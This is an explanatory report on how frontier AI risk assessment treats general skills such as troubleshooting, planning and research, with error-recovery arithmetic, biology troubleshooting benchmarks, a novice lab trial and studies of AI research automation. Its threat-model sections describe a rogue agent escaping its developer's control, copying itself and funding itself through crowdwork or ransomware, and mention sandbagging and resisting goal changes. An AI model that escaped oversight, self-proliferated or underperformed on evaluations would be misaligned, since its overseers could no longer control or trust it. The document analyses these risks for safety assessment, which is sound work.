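# General enabling capabilities in AI risk assessment: skills that recur across threat models

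## What are general enabling capabilities, and how could they drive risk?

General enabling capabilities are skills that help an AI model in almost any field and that several routes to severe harm also require. Examples include working out why a piece of equipment has stopped working, keeping a project going through fifty steps, and persuading a stranger to run an errand. These skills differ from specialised knowledge, such as how a given virus behaves in culture or which flaw lets an intruder into a given mail server. Companies and governments decide what to test and when to demand stronger safeguards based partly on which kind of ability they think makes a model dangerous.

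### The vocabulary of risk assessment

Assessors usually start from a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what AI would add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to what AI could contribute, or start with an AI capability and work forward to its misuse. Threat modelling comes from cybersecurity and national security. The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) calls it "systemic risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a narrower meaning among security engineers.

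Assessors use a threat model to decide which abilities to look for, and a dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test for one of them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these tests from tests of propensity, meaning how readily a model does something harmful. For example, a model may be capable of writing a working attack on a server but have little propensity to launch one unasked. A model can also have a high propensity for harm without the capability to carry it out.

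A score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Under the EU Code, developers should elicit at least as well as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Without that effort, a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill, refused the question, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging).

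Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. In one design from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a weapons project, some with a model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. The comparison guards against crediting a model with help that a search engine gives just as well.

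All these kinds of results feed into capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists these thresholds first among the shared elements, though the companies sort autonomy and other general abilities into categories of their own.

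### Four threats and six skills

Four threat models recur in this literature. In the first, a small group uses a model to build and release a biological weapon. In the second, attackers break into the systems that run a hospital or a power grid, either with a model's help or by releasing an agent, a model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions with tools. In the third, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than anyone can oversee. In the fourth, an agent escapes its developer's control, copies itself on to rented machines and earns the money to pay for them.

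| Threat model | Trouble-shooting | Planning | Research | Programming | Obtaining resources | Enlisting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Some versions | No | Yes | Some versions |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Some versions | Yes | Some versions | Some versions |
| Runaway AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some versions | No |
| Self-sustaining rogue agent | Yes | Yes | Some versions | Yes | Yes | Some versions |

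The marks are judgements, informed by how Shevlane and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum describe these threats, and another analyst could fairly change several of them. "Some versions" covers a wide range of cases. Copying a known pathogen by an established method takes laboratory skill, while creating a new one takes original science. A person with a laboratory may need no accomplice, but software can't do the physical work itself, and in Shevlane and colleagues' description a model assembles a bioweapon only with human assistance. An intruder can do a lot with published software flaws, or can do the research to find unreported ones. AI research inside a large company already has computing power, whereas an outside group would have to find some. The rogue agent needs income, and Shevlane and colleagues suggest crowdwork or ransomware as sources. It might also need an insider, such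 as an engineer it has persuaded to help.

Troubleshooting and planning have a "Yes" in every row. This is weaker evidence of their importance than it seems, because any long project runs into problems that have to be fixed. Building a bridge or running a clinical trial would also get a "Yes" in both columns.

Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes provide a capability that the model lacks. In a biological weapons project, a competent organiser can do the planning and leave the technical questions to the model. A rogue agent has no cooperative user, so it must have each skill itself or find a way to buy it. Evidence that a model plans poorly is therefore more reassuring about the risk from rogue agents than about the risk from biological weapons.

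### An ingredient, a predictor or the scarce input

The statement that general skills drive risk can mean three different things. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept any one and reject the other two.

The weakest claim is that a general skill is an ingredient of many harms. To support it, an analyst writes out the steps of a threat model, has experts in the field check them, and marks the steps that would fail without the skill. Records of past attempts also help. This is a low standard, since even literacy meets it. Shevlane and colleagues faced this difficulty when they listed dangerous capabilities. They left out "generically useful" ones, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, but granted that these could contribute to the same harms.

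The claim that a general skill predicts performance on dangerous tasks is statistical. Supporting it requires scores from many models on both kinds of test, followed by a successful forecast for models that weren't used to fit the relation. Developers already act on a version of this claim when they carry out what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. They compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe enough to release, and if the new model does consistently worse, they infer that it is safe enough too. The Forum recommends using tests of mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving for this comparison, because scores on them tend to correlate with scores in specialised fields.

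A test of a general capability can predict dangerous skills even if that capability doesn't contribute to them. Larger and better-trained models improve at most things together, so mathematics scores could track skill in virology even if growing a virus required no mathematics. A capability can also be necessary for every threat but useless for predicting which models are more dangerous, as reading would be if every leading model read English easily. And a correlation that holds on average can fail in a specific area. The Forum warns that two models may perform similarly on general tests even though one is better in an area relevant to a threat. Its example is a new type of input or output that makes a model more useful in the laboratory, which could justify a thorough assessment even if the model's general scores lag behind the frontier.

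The claim that matters most for policy is that a general skill is the scarce input, so improving it raises the risk. It is the only claim about what would happen if models got better at the skill and all else stayed the same. To test it, researchers have to change the skill, or people's access to a model that has it, while holding materials, prior knowledge and motivation fixed, and see whether more attempts succeed. A bottleneck assessment takes fewer resources. Experts name the missing ability that now stops attackers, and testers check whether a model supplies it. The conclusion depends on whether the experts chose the right bottleneck. Simulating the whole sequence of steps avoids that assumption but takes more resources.

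A little arithmetic shows why an ingredient need not be the scarce input. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the group gets the materials (probability *m*), has the specialised knowledge (*k*) and overcomes the practical faults that arise (*t*), and suppose for simplicity that these are independent. The chance of success is then

*P = m × k × t.*

With invented values of 0.02 for materials, 0.9 for knowledge and 0.5 for troubleshooting, *P* is 0.009. A model that made troubleshooting perfect would double *P* to 0.018, but the chance would stay under 2% because it can't exceed the value for materials. Where materials are easy to get, at *m* = 0.8, the same improvement raises *P* from 0.36 to 0.72, a gain of 36 percentage points rather than about one. If output instead depends only on the weakest input, better troubleshooting adds nothing until materials are no longer the weakest.

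Intent is represented by the number of groups that try. Multiplying that number by *P* gives the expected number of successes, so where almost nobody tries, a large rise in *P* may change little in practice. A higher *P* could also tempt more people to try, which would raise both quantities. History is only a partial guide. Shevlane and colleagues observe that even well-resourced terrorist groups set on causing extreme harm often fail. Those groups had motive and money, so they lacked something else, but we can't tell from this alone whether it was materials, specialised knowledge or the ability to carry out a complicated project.

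The best argument for taking general skills seriously is that *m*, *k* and *t* may not be independent. Someone who plans well and recovers from mistakes may also find a supplier, learn the biology faster and keep accomplices on side, so one improvement could raise all three together. Specialised knowledge of a single virus does not have such a broad effect. This mechanism is plausible, but its strength has to be measured by experiment for each threat. It will vary with the actor, since a state laboratory has staff who can troubleshoot and a lone novice does not. It will also change over time. Once models make one input easy to obtain, another becomes the constraint, and prevention has to rely more on controlling that other input, for example by checking who buys dangerous materials.

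### General skills in published lists

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes named nine dangerous capabilities. Most are plainly offensive: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and weapons acquisition. The list also includes AI development, self-proliferation and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested). Long-horizon planning is listed as a dangerous capability in its own right. To meet its definition, a model must make plans with many interdependent steps, within and across many domains, and adapt them when it meets obstacles or adversaries. It must also do this in novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error.

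The paper does not measure how much planning adds to any particular harm, so its inclusion of planning supports only the claim that planning is an ingredient. It says the riskiest scenarios will combine several capabilities, and it leaves which combinations are worst to further research. In the meantime, it proposes a rule of thumb that judges a model by its whole profile of capabilities rather than by any single skill, such as planning. Under this rule, a model is treated as highly dangerous if that profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

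The EU Code covers general skills more fully. Its drafters describe it as a voluntary tool that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, in a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. An appendix lists fourteen model capabilities, starting with offensive cyber skills and weapons-related skills. Further down are capabilities "to operate autonomously", to learn new tasks adaptively, to plan, forecast or strategise over long horizons, and to use tools, including ordinary computer interfaces.

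The Code treats these entries as potential sources of systemic risk, meaning factors that "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to such a risk. This wording is close to the definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) quotes from international risk-management standards. The Code then names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Autonomy, planning and tool use are not among these four. The Code treats them as factors that can contribute to a risk, and a developer still has to specify which risk and how.

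Alongside capabilities, the Code lists propensities, such as lawlessness or a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. It separately lists affordances and context, including the tools and computing power available to the model, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders. Several of these could be the scarce input in a given scenario, so the Code is a better starting point for the strongest claim than a list of skills alone. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that affordances and deployment context have received less systematic attention as sources of risk.

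*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides a risk scenario into three elements: a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. It applies a framework by the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. For cyberattacks, the environments range from anonymous criminal hosting, through a network of more than fifty hijacked machines, to a state operation with a private store of undisclosed software flaws. A model with the same skills would pose a different risk in each. The threat source can be a person or a tendency of the model itself. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists malicious outsiders as the source of misuse risks and the model's own propensity to undermine control as the source of loss-of-control risks.

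In this scheme an enabling capability is not necessarily a general one. The report's section on cyberattacks divides capability into specialised security knowledge and general abilities such as reasoning, coding and tool use. It then combines them in a single score,

*Capability score = ½ × (average on general tests) + ½ × (average on domain-specific tests),*

after rescaling each test so that the weakest model in the sample gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. The equal weights are a convention, with no estimate behind them of what attackers lack. A model with 0.8 on the general half and 0.2 on the specialised half gets 0.5, and so does a model with the figures reversed, although the two might help quite different attackers. Where no specialised tests exist, the general average stands for the whole, which takes the predictive claim for granted. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI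 Risk Management Framework in Practice*, brought the laboratory's assessment up to version 1.5 in February 2026.

American companies use the word "enabling" just as broadly. Meta counts a capability as enabling if it is "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the term "enabling capability thresholds" with an example from Meta, PhD-level proficiency in biology, which is specific to one domain. So when a developer reports that a model lacks the enabling capabilities for some harm, it may mean planning skills, knowledge of biology or both, and readers have to check the tests to find out which.

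## How much do troubleshooting and error recovery matter to harmful projects?

A project with many steps can fail even when every step is easy, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil all the work that follows. Specialised knowledge makes mistakes less common, while troubleshooting lets people recover from them by noticing that a result looks wrong, finding the cause and fixing it.

### Errors and repairs over a long project

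Suppose a project has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *q*, and the people or agents doing the work notice and repair a share *r* of those failures. Each step then does lasting damage with probability *q*(1 − *r*), and the chance of finishing is

*P(finish) = (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ.*

In a project with 50 steps and a 2% failure rate per step, a group that repairs none of its errors finishes about 36% of the time. If it repairs four in five, only 0.4% of steps fail permanently and the chance of finishing rises to 82%. Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 0.4% would have the same effect. A beginner who makes many errors but repairs most of them can therefore do as well as a careful expert who repairs none.

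The benefit depends heavily on the length of the project. These figures all use a 2% failure rate:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 45% |

Fixing errors hardly affects the chance of completing a five-step project, but it raises the chance of completing a 200-step project from near zero to fair. In the earlier formula *P = m × k × t*, this changes only *t*, the troubleshooting term.

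The formula assumes that errors are independent and that repairs take no time or supplies, and neither assumption quite holds in practice. Some errors also can't be repaired. For example, an intruder who trips an alarm can't undo the warning to the defenders. A well-supplied group can, however, start again from the beginning. Three full attempts at 36% each give a 74% chance that at least one succeeds, provided the group can tell that the earlier ones failed.

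Errors also cluster. If half of all groups never make errors and the other half fail at 4% of steps, the average failure rate is 2%, but 56% of projects finish without any repair, compared with 36% if every group failed at the same rate. Most of those successes come from the groups that never make errors. Within a single project, however, one error can make the next more likely, which leaves more to repair.

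### Written tests of laboratory troubleshooting

Much of the skill of fixing a failed experiment is tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into writing and usually learn by watching and practising. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye as examples. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, publishing a method doesn't help them much, but a model that can coach them through faults might. Developers mostly test for that ability with written questions.

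The Virology Capabilities Test is the best known of these. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it to measure practical troubleshooting help for virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model built for programming scored roughly level with the human expert baseline, and other open-source models did at least as well.

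OpenAI uses a separate set of 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which also include images. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an average human score of 40%. Every model in the comparison exceeded that score, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest as of August 2025.

The same models did worse relative to people on ProtocolQA, a test of ordinary laboratory methods. It is one of eight categories in LAB-Bench, a collection of 2,457 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science. FutureHouse took published protocols, introduced errors by changing or omitting steps, and described the result. The test-taker picks the change that would fix the procedure. OpenAI converted 108 of these questions to short-answer format, which is harder because it lists no options, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a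 year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the scientists' consensus answers scored 54%. All the models scored below both figures.

The human baselines on OpenAI's two tests are close, at 40% and 42%, so the reversal comes mainly from differences in the models' scores. Those differences could reflect the subject matter, the question format or how much relevant material was in the training data. A developer who reported only one of these tests would give a misleading picture of the models' overall troubleshooting ability.

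Newer tests are harder. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces ProtocolQA2, which uses longer and more complex protocols and sometimes requires the model to find the error in the published document itself. The most recent scores come from *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), which presents a system called ProtoPilot. It reports 63.2% for ProtoPilot, 62.0% for Gemini 3 Pro with tools and 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. ProtoPilot's developers made these measurements themselves and the gap at the top is small, so the ranking means little. Access to tools raised scores in every model family they tried, so a test without tools may understate what a determined user could get from a model.

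*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) describes two more tests of this type. In BioLP-bench, a model has to identify the step responsible for a critical mistake deliberately added to a protocol. In OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, it has to find and correct faults in scenarios written by experts. LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* leaderboard lists only one model, xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, at 37.0%. One score can't show how models in general perform, but it suggests that this kind of test was still far from solved when xAI released that model.

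### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested how using AI models affects novices' laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some biology questions. Participants had an equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no protocols or teacher.

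The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish. In the full sample, no single task showed a statistically significant difference. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

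This is weak evidence of no effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the fact, they pooled all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes both a modest reduction in success and more than a doubling.

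The AI group did better on a finer measure. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the last step of the cloning task. The trial can't show whether a group with more than eight weeks would turn this partial progress into a finished product or only fail at a later step.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests may overestimate the help that novices get, partly because experts write the questions. An expert's question already describes clearly what went wrong, in the right technical terms. A novice has to notice the fault, describe it to the model, judge whether the answer makes sense and then make the repair by hand.

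In the repair formula, *r* is the product of the chances of noticing an error, diagnosing it and carrying out the repair. Written tests mainly measure diagnosis. In an invented example, a model raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 90%. For a novice who notices half of all errors and carries out half of all repairs correctly, *r* rises from 0.10 to about 0.23, and the chance of finishing 50 steps at a 2% failure rate per step rises from 40% to 46%. For an expert who manages both at 95%, the chance of finishing rises from 53% to 83%. A model could therefore outperform virologists on written tests and do little for beginners, but still be a serious help to trained people. This makes a trial with novices poor evidence about the risk from a group that already includes a biologist.

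The participants' records partly fit this account. In the cloning task, the models often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. This failure reflects the models' knowledge as well as the novices' judgement, and better models could fix it. Users also left some of the models' abilities unused. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, even though most questions on the Virology Capabilities Test require one. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it is doubtful that heavier use alone would have changed the outcome.

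The evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if some skills are easier to learn by watching. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without AI or a mentor, far more than the researchers had expected. Tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than specialists assume, at least for tasks that people can watch on video and repeat many times.

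The trial leaves out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The models used are also more than a year old now. The trial is most useful to assessors for interpreting scores on written tests. A low score after a serious effort at elicitation is some reassurance that a model can't diagnose faults, while a high score shows that it can, but not how much a given user would gain.

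### Error recovery in software agents

A software agent notices, diagnoses and repairs its own errors, so researchers can look for all three steps in the record of a run. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1 for METR. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures but only 2 of the o1 failures. Giving up too early accounted for 8 GPT-4 failures and 16 o1 failures. These counts aren't directly comparable, because o1 had solved more of the easy tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. They do suggest that o1 got stuck in loops much less often than GPT-4, but that giving up too early remained a problem. Both models are old, and the samples are small.

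Others have tried to infer recovery from how success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a human would need. Success then falls like the activity of a radioactive sample,

*S(t) = 2^(−t/h),*

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that needs to succeed 80% of the time can take on tasks only about a third as long as at 50%, and for 99% the tasks must be about 70 times shorter.

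Ord thought this pattern was indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The curve for human workers fell more slowly at long durations, possibly because people are better at correcting themselves. But the repair formula gives a constant hazard for any fixed *q* and *r*. An agent that errs at 2% of steps and repairs four in five errors has the same curve as one that errs at 0.4% and repairs none. An agent can therefore have a constant hazard and still recover very well, so showing that agents recover poorly would require evidence about the errors themselves.

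In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate (the chance of failing at each point in a task, given no failure so far) in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution *S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)*, where λ sets the time scale and *k* determines whether the hazard rate falls (below 1), stays constant (at 1) or rises (above 1). The estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail as it continues.

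Ord had raised another explanation in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose half of the tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. In the first minute, the average risk is 5.5%. After half an hour, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 1.5%, although no task has become safer.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general for curves of this kind. A fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard inside each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these. Under a constant hazard, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance of one success on a task twice as long, and a rising or falling hazard shifts that relation in a known direction. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence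 of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which these data can't confirm. Success curves therefore don't yet show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

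Experiments that control the errors directly are more informative. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15.

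To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and it breaks the formula's assumption of independence, because each error raises *q* for later steps. Larger models did better with long records but were still vulnerable to records containing errors. The Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Ignoring earlier answers protects a model in a test where each turn stands on its own, but in a real project an agent often has to look back to find what went wrong.

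Later work suggests that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models an incorrect draft solution and told them to check it before writing their own. On a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the score of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's score barely changed, from 89% to 88%, though it fell about six points on a similar set from 2025. Telling the models that the draft was wrong generally didn't restore their performance. The drafts came from a few of the open models, so most of the 11 were tested on another model's mistakes rather than their own.

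The same weakness appears when small models use tools. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), recording a failed call usually made a small model more likely to issue it again. The effect held for at least 90% of individual items, and most of it came simply from having the text of the call in the record. This is the looping that Kwa and colleagues saw in GPT-4. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that deleting the failure from the record, a seemingly obvious remedy, backfires when the consequences remain in the agent's environment. An agent that has corrupted a file, for instance, needs to know that it did so.

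*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of *r*, based on 1,259 recorded runs of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across several applications. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. Two AI models marked the errors and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, the agent got back on track by continuing, with no recorded sign that it had recognised the mistake.

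With a repair rate of 52%, the 50-step project with a 2% failure rate succeeds about 62% of the time, compared with 36% without repair. This estimate is rough because Duan and colleagues counted errors still unresolved when the run ended, and some of those may not have ruined the task. The repair rate also comes from ordinary office and web work, where a wrong click usually produces a visible result and the agent can try again. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled more where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for information. An agent inside a defended network would face both problems, and the defenders might notice its mistakes before it did.

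## Does general research ability raise risk in every scientific domain?

Research ability is the ability to find out something nobody knew before, whereas troubleshooting gets a known procedure to work. It includes choosing a question, designing an experiment that could answer it, interpreting an unclear result and deciding what to try next. A model with this ability could be more dangerous because someone could use it directly in a hazardous field, for example to develop a new kind of weapon. An AI company could also use it to build better models, which might then be more dangerous in every field. Most of the measurements from 2026 concern AI research, so their relevance to biology and chemistry depends on whether progress in AI research carries over to those fields.

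### Known weapons and novel weapons

Several developers set separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with novel ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against 2021 tools. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches Critical if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and it commits to halting further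 development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers existing chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Google DeepMind's biosecurity levels are similar. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) summarises them as help for non-experts with known threats and help for experts with novel ones.

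The two levels are separated because they differ in scale of harm and in the skills they require. OpenAI associates the High level with more frequent terrorist attacks of a familiar kind, and the Critical level with a possible death toll in the millions and few defences. A group copying a known weapon can follow earlier work and compare its results with a published description. It is more likely to be held back by a lack of materials, practical skill or help with troubleshooting. A group that wants a novel weapon has no established method, so it has to choose among designs that mostly fail and work out why they failed.

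An invented example from ordinary chemistry shows how much research ability can add to a search like this. A laboratory wants a new catalyst, can test 20 candidates a year, and one candidate in 200 works. Its chance of finding at least one in a year is

*P = 1 − (1 − 1/200)²⁰,*

or about 10%. If a model helps the chemists choose better, so that one candidate in 50 works, the chance rises to 33%. A laboratory that is copying a published catalyst gains nothing from this help, because it already knows which one to make. Money can also substitute for research skill. The first laboratory would reach the same 33% without any model if it could afford to test 80 candidates a year. Research ability therefore helps most where a group has expertise but can't run many experiments.

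OpenAI's two levels don't isolate research ability, however. The first part of Critical differs from High in both the threat, which is novel rather than known, and the user, who is an expert rather than a novice. An expert can supply judgement that the model lacks, so a model could meet this part as a strong assistant without being a good independent scientist. The part of Critical about full automation includes existing regulated threats, so a model could meet it by carrying out known work reliably, with little original science.

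### AI research as a common cause

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York suggest that skill at machine-learning research is a potential common cause of the other risks on Google DeepMind's list: autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. In traditional safety engineering, the field they come from, a common cause is a single problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, that makes several systems fail at about the same time. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not measure the effect.

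Engineers care about common causes because they undermine the assumption that failures are independent. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a shared problem defeats both in 0.5% of cases, they fail together at least 50 times as often. Similarly, an AI company might plan on reaching biological and cyber thresholds years apart, with time to prepare for each, but a sudden acceleration in research could bring both within months. OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement for a related reason, because new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight practices can identify and mitigate them.

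The full argument depends on four conditions. Models must do enough of the work to speed up AI research as a whole, and faster research must produce more capable models sooner. Those models must improve in hazardous fields as well as in programming and mathematics, and safeguards and outside defences must improve more slowly than the models. The evidence is strongest for faster AI research and much weaker for improvement in hazardous fields.

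Drawing on their own discipline, McDermid and colleagues caution that nobody can assess the risk or benefit of autonomy outside a particular application. They say it could also be a common cause of many harms, but the same ability could help find biomarkers for cancer. This is a fair objection to treating research skill as dangerous in itself. It is a weaker objection to the worry about speed, because a company that can't keep up with its own models has a problem however its customers use them.

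### From benchmarks to records of real research

Early tests gave agents research tasks with a clear score. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, contains open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed them so that most human experts could make progress in eight hours. In the original results, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours in total. In OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, agents had to reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent at the time scored 21% on average.

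Both benchmarks mainly test execution. The agent knows what it has to improve in RE-Bench and what the original researchers found in PaperBench, so it doesn't have to decide whether a question is worth asking. The results are also out of date, because today's models are far stronger than the ones tested. By early 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests, scoring too close to the top for the tests to be informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes the same problem with the company's best task-based tests that summer. Assessors have therefore turned to records of real research, which are more realistic but harder to check.

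Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a more open task by giving research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers had been written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. This suggests that competent engineering was not enough to produce research that specialists would accept. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, however, because agents that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The judges also had their own approach to the question, which made them well placed to find errors but perhaps harder to persuade.

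OpenAI made a larger claim in September 2026, saying in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' study, because a system can be useful as an intern without being able to produce a good paper alone.

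Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so errors in Claude's ratings of its own contribution could affect the figure.

The index also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress. Suppose that people lead 100 projects and Claude leads one. If Claude then takes on 34 small projects that nobody would have bothered with before, its share rises from about 1% to 26%, even though people still lead 100. In reality, Claude may well have taken over important work. A rise this large in six months still indicates a change in how Anthropic does research, but the index alone can't show how much faster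 the research goes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR has examined Anthropic's evidence on this question twice. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR accepted that conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

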